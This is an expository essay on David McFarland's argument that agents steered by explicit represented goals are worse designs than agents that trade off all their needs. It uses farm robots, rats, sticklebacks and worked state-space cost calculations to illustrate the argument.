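# Goals or trade-offs: whether goal-directed agents can be well designed

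## What counts as a goal-directed agent?

In the strict sense, a goal-directed agent is an animal, person or machine whose behaviour is guided by an explicit internal representation of a state it is to reach. David McFarland, an Oxford biologist who studied animal behaviour, rejected the common assumption that any capable agent works this way. He argued that an agent guided by represented goals copes badly with many needs at once, and that in a good design every relevant factor can influence every choice. Whether he was right depends partly on evidence about animals and robots, and partly on what counts as a goal.

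Suppose an engineer has to build a robot that will patrol a large farm unattended. The robot burns fuel, loses cooling water on hot days and has to avoid tractors. A rat on the same farm has similar problems, since it needs food and water and has to avoid owls. The engineer proposes to build goals into the robot, starting with the goal of getting to the fuel pump when the tank runs low. McFarland had separate names for three kinds of machine that would fit this proposal. The first would wander until it touched the pump, then stop. The second would have sensors and wheels arranged so that it tended to end up at the pump. The third would store the pump's position and work to reduce its distance from it.

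### Three kinds of goal system

A *goal-achieving* system can recognise an end state when it reaches it, and then changes its behaviour, but no representation of that state guides it there. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a reader's short summary of McFarland's scheme, gives the example of a doorbell buzzer. The recognition can be entirely implicit. In the farm robot, it might be a switch that cuts the motor when the fuel nozzle engages.

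A *goal-seeking* system tends towards an end state because of how it is built. The summary's example is a marble spinning in a bowl until it comes to rest in the middle. Nothing in the marble or the bowl represents that resting place. In McFarland's words, such a system works towards its end "without the goal being represented within the system". The quotation comes from a review of his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, quoted in the blog post *Guilty Robots* (2009).

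A *goal-directed* system contains a representation of the end state, and that representation helps to cause the behaviour. In a thermostat, which is a very simple case, the dial setting represents the temperature the householder wants, and the mechanism compares it with the room temperature and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. Human planning is far more elaborate. The representation is explicit in the sense that one could in principle find the part of the system that carries the information. Lanz and McFarland, in *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), add that a representation needs a user, meaning a system that can access the information and uses it. A thermostat arguably meets that standard, though some theorists ask for more. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes goals by their capacity to override, on rational grounds, behaviour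 such as habit, and holds that they combine with knowledge of the world to guide action flexibly. Unlike a thermostat, someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon can meet that test.

These differences are not always visible from outside. For example, one robot of each kind might start at one end of a straight passage, with a fuel pump at the other end and a lamp above the pump. The goal-achieving robot rolls forward, bounces off the walls and stops when the nozzle engages. The goal-seeking robot has light sensors wired to its wheels so that it turns towards the brighter side and slows down as the light grows stronger, and it also stops at the pump. The goal-directed robot stores the pump's coordinates, compares them with an estimate of its own position and drives so as to reduce the difference. An observer who sees only that the robots reach the pump and stop cannot tell which is which.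 Moving the lamp would draw the goal-seeking robot away, but this would not show which kind of robot it was, since a robot with an explicit representation of the goal "next to the lamp" would also follow the lamp.

Animals present the same difficulty. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) reports experiments suggesting that *Portia*, a hunting spider, follows a simple rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, which is enough to bring it to its prey by the most direct route. Its behaviour still looks like planning, because it appears to survey the ground before setting off on a detour and lets its prey out of sight to get round an obstacle.

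McFarland made a related point with two imaginary sheepdog robots, in an extract from his book that Oxford University Press published on its blog. The type-I robot always keeps the flock together, matching its pace to the slowest sheep. The type-II robot does the same until its handler, who wants to leave a lame sheep behind, repeatedly orders it to speed up. It then speeds up, leaves that sheep and rounds up the rest. The handler is tempted to conclude that the robot understood what he wanted. He can check by asking the designer how the robot works, which he couldn't do with a dog.

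### Action selection and holistic control

At any moment the farm robot could drive to the pump, drive to the water tap, continue its patrol, hide from a tractor or stand still, but it cannot do all of these at once. *Action selection* means choosing which possible action an agent performs now. In *Intelligence by Design*, a thesis on engineering artificial agents, Bryson (2001) treats this problem as central to intelligence. She describes intelligence as search, including the search for the agent's next action, and counts an agent as complex when it must arbitrate between goals or behaviours that may conflict.

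The choice depends on both internal and external factors. *Internal factors* are conditions of the agent's own body, such as the robot's fuel level, water level and engine temperature. *External factors* are conditions of its surroundings, such as the distance to the pump, the position of the tractor and the hour of the day. Neither is enough alone. An empty tank gives the robot a reason to look for fuel but no direction to drive in, and a nearby pump is of little use when the tank is full. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) divides the same problem in animals into what the animal needs and why, where and when it can get it, and how.

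*Holistic control* is control in which every relevant internal and external factor can affect the choice of action at every moment. Suppose the robot sets off for the pump with its tank at 30 per cent and its water at 50 per cent. On one design, it adopts the goal "full tank" when it sets off, and until it reaches that state, only facts that bear on reaching it influence what it does. A tractor blocking the track would affect its actions, but its falling water level would not. Under holistic control, the water level keeps its influence throughout the journey, so the robot may drink first if the level drops far enough or if it happens to pass the tap.

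The definition requires only that each factor *can* alter the choice. On most journeys the water level will make no difference, and a holistic robot may drive straight to the pump, as a single-minded one would. A design without goals is not necessarily holistic. The lamp-following robot in the passage represents no goal, but it responds only to light. Much of the dispute over design is about whether a represented goal can be one influence among others in holistic control, or whether steering by a goal means ignoring some of the other influences.

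### Serving an end, seeming to have one, and representing one

Discussions of goals tend to conflate three claims that need not all be true of the same behaviour. The first is that the behaviour *serves* an end, meaning that natural selection or a designer favoured it because of some effect it has. The second is that an observer can *describe* the behaviour as aimed at an end, and perhaps predict it well by doing so. The third is that a representation of the end, inside the agent, *causes* the behaviour. An agent is goal-directed in the strict sense only if the third claim is true.

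Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists sometimes explain this by saying that the workers want the queen's offspring raised instead. The description is convenient, and the behaviour does serve an end, but Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for such a want to be a plausible cause. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs to the tip of a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws there. An observer could easily describe the tip as the ant's goal, but the climb benefits the parasite, which needs a sheep to swallow the ant, and does the ant no good. Representation without benefit is also possible. A person's representation of a train ticket can keep them searching the house for an hour when the ticket has already gone out with the rubbish.

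Even when behaviour plainly serves an end, that end may differ from the one an observer would identify. Freshwater plankton, for example, rise and sink during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that an observer experimenting with artificial lamps would conclude that the goal of this movement is a steady level of light. He thought its function, the benefit that explains why it evolved, was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha accepts this distinction between goal and function, but thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. On either account, the movement keeps the plankton alive by securing something that goes along with the light level they respond to.

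The word "goal" does not settle what counts as a goal-directed agent. *Goals and targets*, a paper on how infants follow other people's actions, defines a goal as an outcome at which an action aims. In its example, the author swings a child round, which makes her laugh and breaks a vase, but only the laughter was the goal. Used this way, the word refers to an actual or possible event in the world and leaves open what goes on in the agent's head. *On representation, goals and cognition* makes a similar distinction, arguing that the notion of a goal differs depending on whether one takes the point of view of the agent, the designer or the naive observer. These viewpoints match the claims above fairly closely. The designer's concerns what behaviour is for, the observer's concerns how best to describe it, and the agent's concerns what the agent represents.

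### Older accounts: Nagel, Mayr and Okasha

Philosophers and biologists had been trying to define goal-directedness for decades before McFarland wrote, and most used the term more broadly than he did. They wanted to identify what a migrating salmon, a developing embryo and a person with a plan have in common, without implying that future events cause present ones.

In 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed identifying goal-directed systems by how their parts fit together, rather than by their resemblance to conscious human purpose. He noted that biologists attribute goals to organisms that have no beliefs or intentions, and that a tadpole's growth into a frog involves nothing much like a desire. One sign of goal-directedness is *plasticity*, which means that the system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. The other is *persistence*, which means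 that internal adjustments keep the system on course when something disturbs it. His example was the human body's regulation of the water in its blood, which stays at about 90 per cent through both drought and heavy drinking.

The lamp-following robot would show both of Nagel's signs, since it finds the pump from anywhere in view of the lamp and corrects itself after a shove. His sense of "goal-directed" therefore covers much that McFarland would call goal-seeking. The marble was a problem for Nagel for the same reason, since it too reaches the middle of the bowl from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge. He added a condition, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure and judges that no version of the approach has succeeded, because behaviour alone leaves the goal too uncertain. No version can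 rule out the marble, identify which of several possible end states is *the* goal, and also allow for goals that an animal never attains, as when a salmon's home stream has dried up.

The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a goal-directed process as one that an evolved program inside the organism guides to an endpoint, where it stops. The program exists before the process begins, so this account does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. Mayr had mainly genetic instructions in mind, but he included "open" programs, which learning can modify, as well as fixed, "closed" ones. He thought feedback makes such a process more precise but does not define it. Within this large class, he called behaviour "purposive" if the animal has a mental representation of its goal and acts to attain it, and he thought such behaviour common in mammals and birds. McFarland's strict sense of "goal-directed"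 is close to Mayr's "purposive".

Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a program yet has no goal, and that nobody can observe the program when judging whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha rejects the objection about observation because how people detect a property is separate from what the property consists in. His own objection is that genes respond to their surroundings at every stage, and that the genome does not much resemble a stored list of instructions. He would still explain goal-directedness by something internal, as Mayr did, but without the program. If goal-directed processes have anything real in common, he argues, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. Otherwise, a tadpole and a planner may seem alike mostly because people are quick to see purpose. The question remains unsettled, and *Mistakes in action* (Hill,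 Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) still describes goal-directedness in biology as philosophically problematic.

Okasha also distinguishes the contexts in which biologists attribute goals. Nagel and Mayr debated the apparent purposiveness of living processes in general, including those in embryos and kidneys. In cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, researchers ask whether particular animals act from mental representations of their goals. Evolutionary biologists often treat a whole organism as if it were a rational agent whose aim is to survive and reproduce. The organism need not represent this aim, but it must have what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall end. Some organisms lack this unity, such as certain male fruit flies that carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome, which spreads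 the X chromosome at the expense of the fly's fertility.

McFarland's question about represented goals belongs to cognitive ethology. His question about good design also draws on evolution, because he treated natural selection as a mindless designer and asked which designs it would favour.

### The Oxford debate

The dispute took shape in seminars at Oxford, where biologists, physiologists, psychologists and philosophers argued about purpose for about two decades. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, the volume that came out of the seminars, Montefiore and Noble (1989) trace the discussions to the philosopher Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Much of the early argument concerned whether observation and experiment could decide between explanations that appeal to purposes and those that do not. That argument assumed a sharp division between questions of fact and questions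 of concept, which the participants had largely given up by the 1980s.

Three scientists (McFarland, Denis Noble and Shawn Lockery) and three philosophers (Alan Montefiore, Kathy Wilkes and Daniel Dennett) wrote the volume. Each contributed an opening statement and then a second chapter replying to the others. Their disagreements did not divide the scientists from the philosophers. McFarland questioned whether the science of animal behaviour needs the concepts of goal-direction and intention at all; Montefiore held that nobody can make sense of language without them; and Noble, a physiologist, accepted that intentionality accounts for human action but denied that intentions cause events in nerves, according to the publisher's summary of Montefiore and Noble. The editors put McFarland's statement first because it had served as a focus for the seminars, and because they suspected that many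 working scientists took something like it for granted without putting it into words.

The seminar participants also tried, and failed, to find a way of telling from observation, however detailed, whether a given piece of behaviour was goal-directed or intentional. Montefiore and Noble thought that more scientific knowledge might one day make this possible, but also that intentionality might not lie in observable behaviour, or in any special kind of feedback loop or set of equations. The participants asked instead why people use such concepts, and whether a satisfactory explanation of human and some animal behaviour needs them. McFarland was the only one of the six to write a third chapter, which the editors placed at the end of the book as the opening of another round.

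## How can one decision weigh many needs and costs at once?

Holistic control lets fuel, cooling water, distance and danger all affect the same choice. These are measured in different units, so an engineer still has to specify how a litre of fuel weighs against a minute near a tractor. To solve this problem, McFarland and his colleagues in the 1970s treated an animal's condition as a point in a space, assigned a cost to every point, and compared activities by how fast each would lower the cost. The method needs no stored description of a state such as "full tank", but it leaves open whether lowering the cost is itself a goal.

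### Needs as positions in a space

McFarland and the biologist Alasdair Houston set out this *state-space* account at length in *Quantitative Ethology* (1981). The space has one axis for each internal quantity that matters to the animal. For the rat on the farm, the axes might show its *deficits*: how short it is of food, how short it is of water, and how far its body temperature is from the best level. The rat's condition at a given moment is a single point, and at the origin every deficit is zero. Going without water pushes the point outwards along the water axis, and drinking brings it back, so a day's behaviour traces a path through the space. If the path went far enough from the origin, it would reach a boundary where the rat dies.

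Some deficits can be measured. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, a study of monkeys working for water, used the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood as a measure of need, because it rises as an animal becomes dehydrated. The experimenters tested the hypothesis that the value of a water reward falls linearly as this concentration falls, reaching zero when the monkey has had enough water.

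A distance along the water axis still means nothing in terms of food, so the account converts each deficit into a cost. Cost here stands for lost fitness, which is roughly the animal's prospect of surviving and leaving offspring. Richard Sibly and McFarland, in a 1976 paper on the fitness of behaviour sequences, let the cost rise with the square of the deficit. If *d* is the size of a deficit and *k* is a constant for how serious that kind of shortage is, the total for food and water is

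cost = *k*(food) × *d*(food)² + *k*(water) × *d*(water)²

Because the deficit is squared, reducing a large deficit lowers the penalty more than reducing a small one by the same amount. With *k* at 1, cutting a deficit from 6 to 5 lowers the penalty by 11, while cutting it from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, use the same penalty and consider this property biologically reasonable. They add that minimising the sum of squares is equivalent to minimising the straight-line distance from the origin, which biologists have used to describe feeding choices in everything from single cells to insect colonies.

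The account needs cost to rise more steeply as a deficit grows. Suppose instead that cost rose in proportion to each deficit and the rat could relieve thirst twice as fast as hunger. It would drink until it had no thirst left, however close it was to starving, because a minute of drinking would always reduce the total cost more than a minute of eating. The exact square matters less, and is partly a mathematical convenience. Adding the two costs is also a simplification, since it implies that hunger is no worse for a parched rat than for one that has just drunk, which is doubtful near the lethal boundary.

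### A rule for the next minute

Suppose an activity reduces a deficit *d* at a steady rate *r*. After a short time *t* the deficit is *d* − *rt*, and its cost has fallen from *kd*² to *k*(*d* − *rt*)², which expands to *kd*² − 2*kdrt* + *kr*²*t*². When *t* is very short the last term is too small to matter, so the cost falls by about 2*kdrt*, a rate of 2*kdr*. The moment-by-moment rule is to calculate 2*kdr* for every available activity and perform the one with the largest value.

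This product combines internal factors, through *d*, with external ones, through *r*. The rate *r* depends largely on how rich the food is and how easily the animal can get at it. In a thesis on robot foraging, Wawerla calls the rule the "D.R.K" or "cue × deficit" model. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, which models how animals learn from rewards, uses an approximation to derive nearly the same product, in which an outcome's value is proportional to both its size and a function of the animal's deprivation.

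Suppose a rat has *k* equal to 1 for both needs. Its food deficit is 6, and eating lowers this by 1 a minute, so eating scores 2 × 6 × 1 = 12. Its water deficit is 4, and drinking lowers this by 2 a minute, so drinking scores 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. The rat should drink, though it is hungrier than it is thirsty, because drinking lowers its total cost faster. Half a minute of drinking takes the water deficit from 4 to 3 and its cost from 16 to 9, a drop of 7. Half a minute of eating takes the food deficit from 6 to 5.5 and its cost from 36 to 30.25, a drop of 5.75.

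Suppose an owl hunts near the water, and each minute there adds 5 to the expected cost. Drinking now scores 16 − 5 = 11, less than the 12 for eating, so the rat eats. After half a minute, its food deficit is down to 5.5 and eating also scores 11, so if it eats slightly longer, it will go to the water despite the owl. A rule that always put safety before thirst would keep the rat away from the water for as long as the owl stayed.

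Many activities affect more than one need, and the rule can allow for this by adding up all the effects. Suppose the rat's only food is salty, so that eating lowers its food deficit by 1 a minute but raises its water deficit by half a unit a minute. The extra thirst takes 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 off the value of eating, which drops from 12 to 8. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, a study of mice that are both hungry and thirsty, notes that a salted liquid food may relieve one need but increase the other over a longer period. Its simulation also includes a two-minute delay between a reward and the resulting change in the felt need. With such a delay, two minutes of drinking would remove the rat's whole water deficit of 4, but its brain would still register a deficit of 4, and a rule that relied on the felt deficit would keep it drinking.

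### Looking further ahead

The rule is based only on how fast each activity lowers the cost now and ignores everything afterwards. In 1976, Sibly and McFarland posed the harder problem of finding the sequence of behaviour that keeps the total cost over a period as low as possible. This is a problem in *optimal control*, the branch of mathematics for steering a changing system at the least total cost.

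A standard method, Pontryagin's maximum principle, gives each deficit a weight. The weight on thirst is the total future cost, per unit of thirst, that the animal would avoid by being slightly less thirsty now. At every moment the animal should perform the activity with the largest product of weight and rate. The short-sighted rule has the same form, but its weight is 2*kd*, which counts only the saving at the present moment, while the full solution also counts the savings at all later moments.

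The two agree when the rates are fixed, deficits change only through what the animal does, and switching between activities carries no penalty. An animal that follows the short-sighted rule then works on the need with the highest 2*kdr* until another need matches it, and afterwards keeps the two equal. The activity that scores highest now never falls behind the others later, so adding up the future values gives the same ranking as comparing the present ones. The rat (without the owl) would drink for half a minute, until both activities scored 12. It would then alternate in very short bouts, spending four-fifths of its time eating and one-fifth drinking, and both deficits would reach zero after another seven and a half minutes.

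Marshall and colleagues describe the same pattern as movement towards a "switching line" and then along it. In their model the animal relieves both needs at the same rate, so the line is where the two deficits are equal. They credit Houston and colleagues with proving in 2011 that always serving the strongest motivation is optimal when alternating carries no penalty. Their simulated animal starts midway between food and water, with deficits of 10 and 10.1 in the runs they illustrate. If both deficits had been 10, the two motivations would have been equal and the animal would not have moved.

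Danger can lead short-sighted and far-sighted rats to act differently. With the owl nearby, the value of drinking is 4 × *d* − 5, which falls to zero when the water deficit is 1.25. A short-sighted rat stops there and stays slightly thirsty until something changes. Removing the rest of the deficit would take about 37 seconds and add about 3 units of danger. If the remaining thirst does about 1.6 units of harm per minute, finishing the drink would make up for the added danger in about two minutes. A far-sighted rat would therefore finish drinking, unless it expected a safer opportunity soon.

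Animals might capture part of this by acting on forecasts. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, a study of the brain region that helps to regulate eating, defines a *predicted deficit* as the present deficit plus all the changes that the animal can foresee from external information. A rat with a water deficit of 2 that could foresee the midday heat adding 3 would act on a deficit of 5. The arithmetic at each moment is simple, but the rule does not provide the forecast it needs.

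### One body and one scale

So far, we have measured the costs relating to food, water and owls in the same units. McFarland and Sibly explained why they expected such a scale in a 1975 paper, "The behavioural final common path". They took the phrase from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used "final common path" in 1906 for the last stage in the nervous system at which rival demands on the same muscles can be resolved. McFarland and Sibly extended the idea to the behaviour of the whole animal, including its perception. A rat has one set of jaws and can be in only one place, so eating and drinking compete for the use of its body even if they start in separate parts of its brain.

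In *Time and the Decider*, the philosopher Spurrett summarises their scheme. All the variables that influence behaviour form a *causal factor space*, with one part for external cues and another for internal factors. The possible activities form a *candidate space*, ordered by which activity displaces which. Combinations of factors that make an activity equally strong lie on the same curve. For example, eating scores 12 for a rat with a food deficit of 6 that can relieve it at 1 a minute, and also for a rat with a deficit of 3 that has found food twice as good. Either rat would stop eating for any activity that scored more than 12.

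McFarland and Sibly concluded that the process that ranks candidate behaviours must take in every relevant motivational variable, and so must lie at "a point of convergence in the motivational organization". The case for a single scale is that the animal can perform only one behaviour at a time, but each candidate depends on a different mixture of factors. The animal needs a shared property to compare them by, and strength on a common scale would work.

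A fixed order of priority would also settle every conflict between needs. An animal could always hide before drinking and drink before eating, without any rate of exchange between them. But it would then hide at the faintest sign of an owl even if it was about to die of thirst. A common scale is needed only if enough of one thing can make up for a given amount of another. It also requires consistent preferences. A rat that preferred eating to drinking, drinking to hiding and hiding to eating could not place the three on any scale, and it might run from one to the next without settling. Similarly, economists worry that people with circular preferences would pay for one exchange after another until they had nothing left.

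John McNamara and Houston gave the biological version of the idea in 1986. They wrote that anyone who wants to explain behaviour by its evolutionary advantage "has to find a 'common currency' for comparing the costs and benefits" of different actions. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, quotes the passage and identifies the currency as fitness. A gram of grain and a second in view of an owl share no physical unit, but both change the number of descendants a rat can expect to leave.

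Fitness is hard to measure, so biologists usually work with a substitute, such as the rate at which an animal gains energy. Spurrett observes that this has worked best within a single kind of activity, such as foraging, and has done much less to explain how animals divide their time between food, mates and safety. Some substitutes do cover two kinds of cost. For example, one rule holds that a foraging animal should minimise its death rate divided by its feeding rate, which is its risk of death per item of food. Suppose an hour in one patch yields 10 items with a 2 in 1,000 chance of death, and an hour in another yields 6 items with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The risk per item is 0.20 in 1,000 in the first patch and about 0.17 in 1,000 in the second, so under this rule the animal should choose the second, even though it provides less food. In *Foraging and predator avoidance*, Gotceitas compared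 this rule with the older principle of maximising energy gain. He offered young bluegill sunfish two patches of artificial vegetation that differed in both food and danger. He writes that the older principle commonly fails when danger varies between patches, and that the newer rule succeeded in an earlier test. However, the newer rule doesn't include hunger, so it gives food and danger the same relative weight for starving and well-fed fish.

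Some psychologists reject a universal scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that people can compare options only with reference to particular "covering values", which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state, and that no single value covers every choice. This is a stronger objection to giving each option a fixed value than to McFarland's account, in which the value of a meal already changes with the animal's state. The objection to McFarland is more serious if the options have no common measure even for one agent in one state. The final common path does not rule this out, because a process that never assigns values to the alternatives can still make a body do one thing at a time.

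### Sticklebacks under threat

Milinski and Heller (1978), in *Influence of a predator on the optimal foraging behaviour of sticklebacks*, tested whether a real animal trades food against danger. Earlier work had dealt with the influence of predators on foraging only hypothetically. They let three-spined sticklebacks, which are small fish, attack a swarm of water fleas. A fish can feed faster in a dense part of the swarm, but it is probably less able to notice an approaching predator there. After Milinski and Heller exposed the sticklebacks to a model of a predatory bird, the fish attacked less dense parts of the swarm and accepted a lower feeding rate. A mathematical model based on Pontryagin's principle gave the same result.

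The moment-by-moment rule gives the same result with invented numbers. Suppose each minute of feeding in the dense part lowers a fish's food deficit by 2 and adds 10 in danger, while each minute at the sparse edge lowers the deficit by 1 and adds 2 in danger. Suppose also that seeing a bird doubles both danger figures.

| State of the fish | Value of the dense part | Value of the sparse edge | Choice |
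|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry (deficit 6), no bird seen | 24 − 10 = 14 | 12 − 2 = 10 | Dense part |
| Hungry (deficit 6), bird seen | 24 − 20 = 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | Sparse edge |
| Partly fed (deficit 3), no bird seen | 12 − 10 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Sparse edge |

Hunger should therefore matter as well as danger, and a later experiment varied both. Johnsen, Birkeland and Jakobsen (1994), in *Swarm location in zooplankton as an anti-predator defence mechanism*, put water fleas at different densities into transparent compartments close to a refuge or far from it. They then let two sticklebacks, either both hungry or both full, attack the compartments. How the fish balanced feeding against safety depended on their hunger and their distance from the refuge. The experiment was mainly about the water fleas, which might protect themselves by swarming where fish feel exposed.

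These experiments are good evidence that danger and food affect the same decision. A fish that fed at the maximum rate until a predator attacked would not have moved to the thinner part of the swarm. The experiments are weaker evidence that fish weigh danger and food on a single scale. A stickleback with the simple rule "after seeing a bird, keep to the edge of the swarm" would have behaved the same way in Milinski and Heller's experiment, and a second simple rule about hunger would account for much of what Johnsen and colleagues found. A stricter test would vary hunger and danger over many levels and check whether the same increase in danger always cancels the same increase in the value of feeding, regardless of whether feeding became more valuable because the fish was hungrier or the swarm was richer. The additive rule predicts that it does, while separate rules of thumb would match that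 pattern only by luck or careful tuning.

### From behaviour to mechanism

Even a perfect match between model and behaviour would not show what mechanism produces the behaviour. Spurrett distinguishes an *ultimate* currency, which describes a pattern in an agent's choices, from a *proximal* one, a set of states inside the agent that represent value and help produce those choices. McNamara and Houston's currency is ultimate. A fish could behave as if it were minimising a sum of squared deficits without anything in its brain representing that sum.

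Marshall and colleagues describe two older models of how an animal alternates between activities. In one, performing an activity strengthens the motivation for it. In the other, the current activity inhibits competing activities until one of them becomes strong enough to take over. Both models reproduced the observed patterns of behaviour, so behaviour alone could hardly distinguish between them.

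The predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* controls its feeding through quite different mechanisms. Gillette, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis potential in feeding behavior of a predatory snail*, found that a well-fed slug needed stronger chemical traces of food before it would bite than a hungry one did. Here, in an animal with a simple nervous system, internal state and external cue combine much as they do in the product *d* × *r*. The slug will also eat almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them. This involves no weighing, because, as Spurrett explains, a hormone released during laying stops the mouth from moving.

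Evidence for a proximal currency comes from experiments in which Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover offered rats a choice between something tasty and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats will work for. The rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values, and from this Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain represents both rewards on a single dimension. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, accepts McFarland and Sibly's argument that an animal needs a common currency to rank its needs, and suggests that the currency is pleasure. Mountaineers are hard for him to explain, since they go to great lengths to do something that hurts. Many brain researchers also separate wanting from liking, and think that only wanting is likely to explain choice.

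The "point of convergence" also faces a physical difficulty. Signals take time to cross a nervous system, so those from the eyes, stomach and limbs reach any one place at different times. Spurrett argues that a central decider that waited for all of them would hesitate visibly, for example whenever a person waved to someone while walking. He prefers the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's idea that the brain prepares several partly specified actions in parallel, and these compete until one goes ahead, sometimes before its details are complete. Estimates of cost and benefit would then be spread widely through the brain. This is compatible with holistic control if "at every moment" allows for some delay, because a factor can affect the choice only once its signal has arrived.

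Computation is a further limit. Choosing the largest of a few products takes little computation, but only because the rule treats needs as independent and ignores the future. An animal that looked ten steps ahead with five possible activities at each step would have nearly ten million sequences to compare. Storing the best response to every situation does not help much, since a table for ten factors with ten levels each would need ten billion entries, and every additional factor would multiply that by ten. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) raises this problem against the models of behavioural ecology, which describe what an animal ought to do but usually not how its nervous system could do it.

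It proposes instead to simulate whole animals, with genes, hormones, perception, emotions and attention, and to let simulated natural selection adjust the machinery. Each animal's decisions depend on its *global organismic state*, which includes its physiology and its subjective "mind". This state resembles McFarland's point, but in a space with many more axes. The animal does not weigh everything, because attention limits the information that reaches the decision, and goals such as staying alive or keeping the body in balance help direct that attention. The framework therefore gives goal-directed control a central place, on the grounds that no real animal could consider every factor all the time.

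## Why might explicit goals make for a worse design?

McFarland thought that an animal or robot that could weigh all its needs against one another had little use for represented goals, and would usually do worse if it steered by them. He made this argument repeatedly over almost twenty years, in his chapters in the 1989 volume edited by Montefiore and Noble, several papers of the early 1990s, and *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The longest treatment is in *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots* (McFarland and Thomas Bösser, 1993), which has one chapter on goals and behaviour and another on the place of a "goal function" in robot design.

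### The argument in four steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection, or a competitive market, favours designs that trade off all the relevant costs and benefits.
2. A goal-directed agent acts so as to close the gap between its present state and the state it represents as its goal.
3. Until the gap closes, factors that have no bearing on it cannot change what the agent does.
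4. A goal-directed agent is therefore a worse design than an agent that trades off costs and benefits all the time.

McFarland's premise about selection combines two ideas. One is what he called the principle of optimal design, which *The point of view of a zoologist* applies to both living and non-living systems. The principle is that if a system can change from one version to the next, its versions will tend towards the best arrangement for the selective pressures or market forces acting on them. He inferred that all successful robots must have certain features in common. In real robots, "as opposed to laboratory toys", he expected the main shared features to depend on how available the robot's essential resources are and how easily the robot can get at them. For the farm robot, these resources are fuel and water, and he expected them to influence the design of its sensors, wheels and way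 of making decisions.

The other idea is that the best arrangement weighs every relevant cost and benefit. McFarland based this idea on his earlier work on costs and deficits, and the principle of optimal design does not imply it. The inference is open to doubt. Selection can only act on variants that exist, and the nerves or circuits that keep track of a factor have costs of their own. McFarland himself stressed thrift. In his 2008 book, he placed his imaginary robots in a market economy and pointed out that nobody would buy one that did not pay for itself. By the same reasoning, an animal should keep track of a factor only if the benefit exceeds the cost, and the best achievable design may ignore many relevant factors.

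The premise about closing a gap follows from McFarland's definition of a goal-directed system, at least in simple cases such as the thermostat.

McFarland held that goal-direction conflicts with trade-off, but the two conflict only if pursuing a goal stops other factors from having any effect. His definition does not include this premise. It requires a representation of the end state to help cause the behaviour, and one cause can operate alongside others. His criticism therefore depends on a separate premise, which is the weakest of the three.

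McFarland also had reasons independent of this argument for avoiding goals. In "The teleological imperative", his second chapter in the 1989 volume, he treated explaining behaviour by its purpose as a disposition people can hardly avoid. If he was right, the fact that an animal seems to have a goal is poor evidence that it represents one.

In 1992 McFarland connected his view with the *frame problem*, a difficulty in classical artificial intelligence. An agent that plans has to work out what each possible action would lead to, but most of the consequences are irrelevant to its decision. If the farm robot drives to the pump, it will burn fuel, wear its tyres, scatter some gravel and leave the barn the same colour. It needs to consider the fuel and perhaps the tyres. But it cannot establish that the gravel is irrelevant without considering it too, and checking every consequence could take so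 long that the robot misses its chance to act. Animals evidently do not get stuck like this. McFarland suggested that they avoid the problem because their decision-making has a different architecture. On a cost-based view, a rat's evolved sensitivity to thirst, heat and danger already determines which consequences of drinking count, so the rat does not deduce them from a description of the world.

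The frame problem is a better argument against planning by forecasting consequences than against goals. A thermostat represents a goal but doesn't face the frame problem, because it makes no predictions. An agent without goals would face it if it tried to forecast the costs of its actions several steps ahead, because it would still have to decide which consequences to forecast.

### Inefficient, unnecessary or absent

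McFarland's writings suggest that represented goals are inefficient, that they are unnecessary, and that animals do not have them. These three conclusions need different evidence, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

To show that goals are inefficient, McFarland has to compare designs for the same job and find that the goal-directed one does worse. The four-step argument is meant to do this in general terms.

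To show that goals are unnecessary, McFarland only has to find a design without them that does equally well. The 2008 book makes such a comparison between two models of how an animal settles competing demands. In the hedonic model, the animal combines its feelings of pleasure and displeasure and adjusts its behaviour to get the best total. In the automaton model, the adjustments are automatic, and the system's tuning produces the best compromise. He thought the fundamental difference was whether the quantity the system maximises is explicit or implicit. If both models predict the same behaviour, the behaviour gives no reason to assume the explicit version.

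McFarland and Bösser also defined intelligent behaviour by its outcome, not by the mechanism that produces it. This makes it easier to argue that goals are unnecessary, since any mechanism with the right outcome will do. But the definition also counts a goal-directed robot as equally intelligent if it behaves as well as a goal-free one, which makes it harder to argue that goals are inefficient. McFarland has to show that the goal-directed robot would behave worse.

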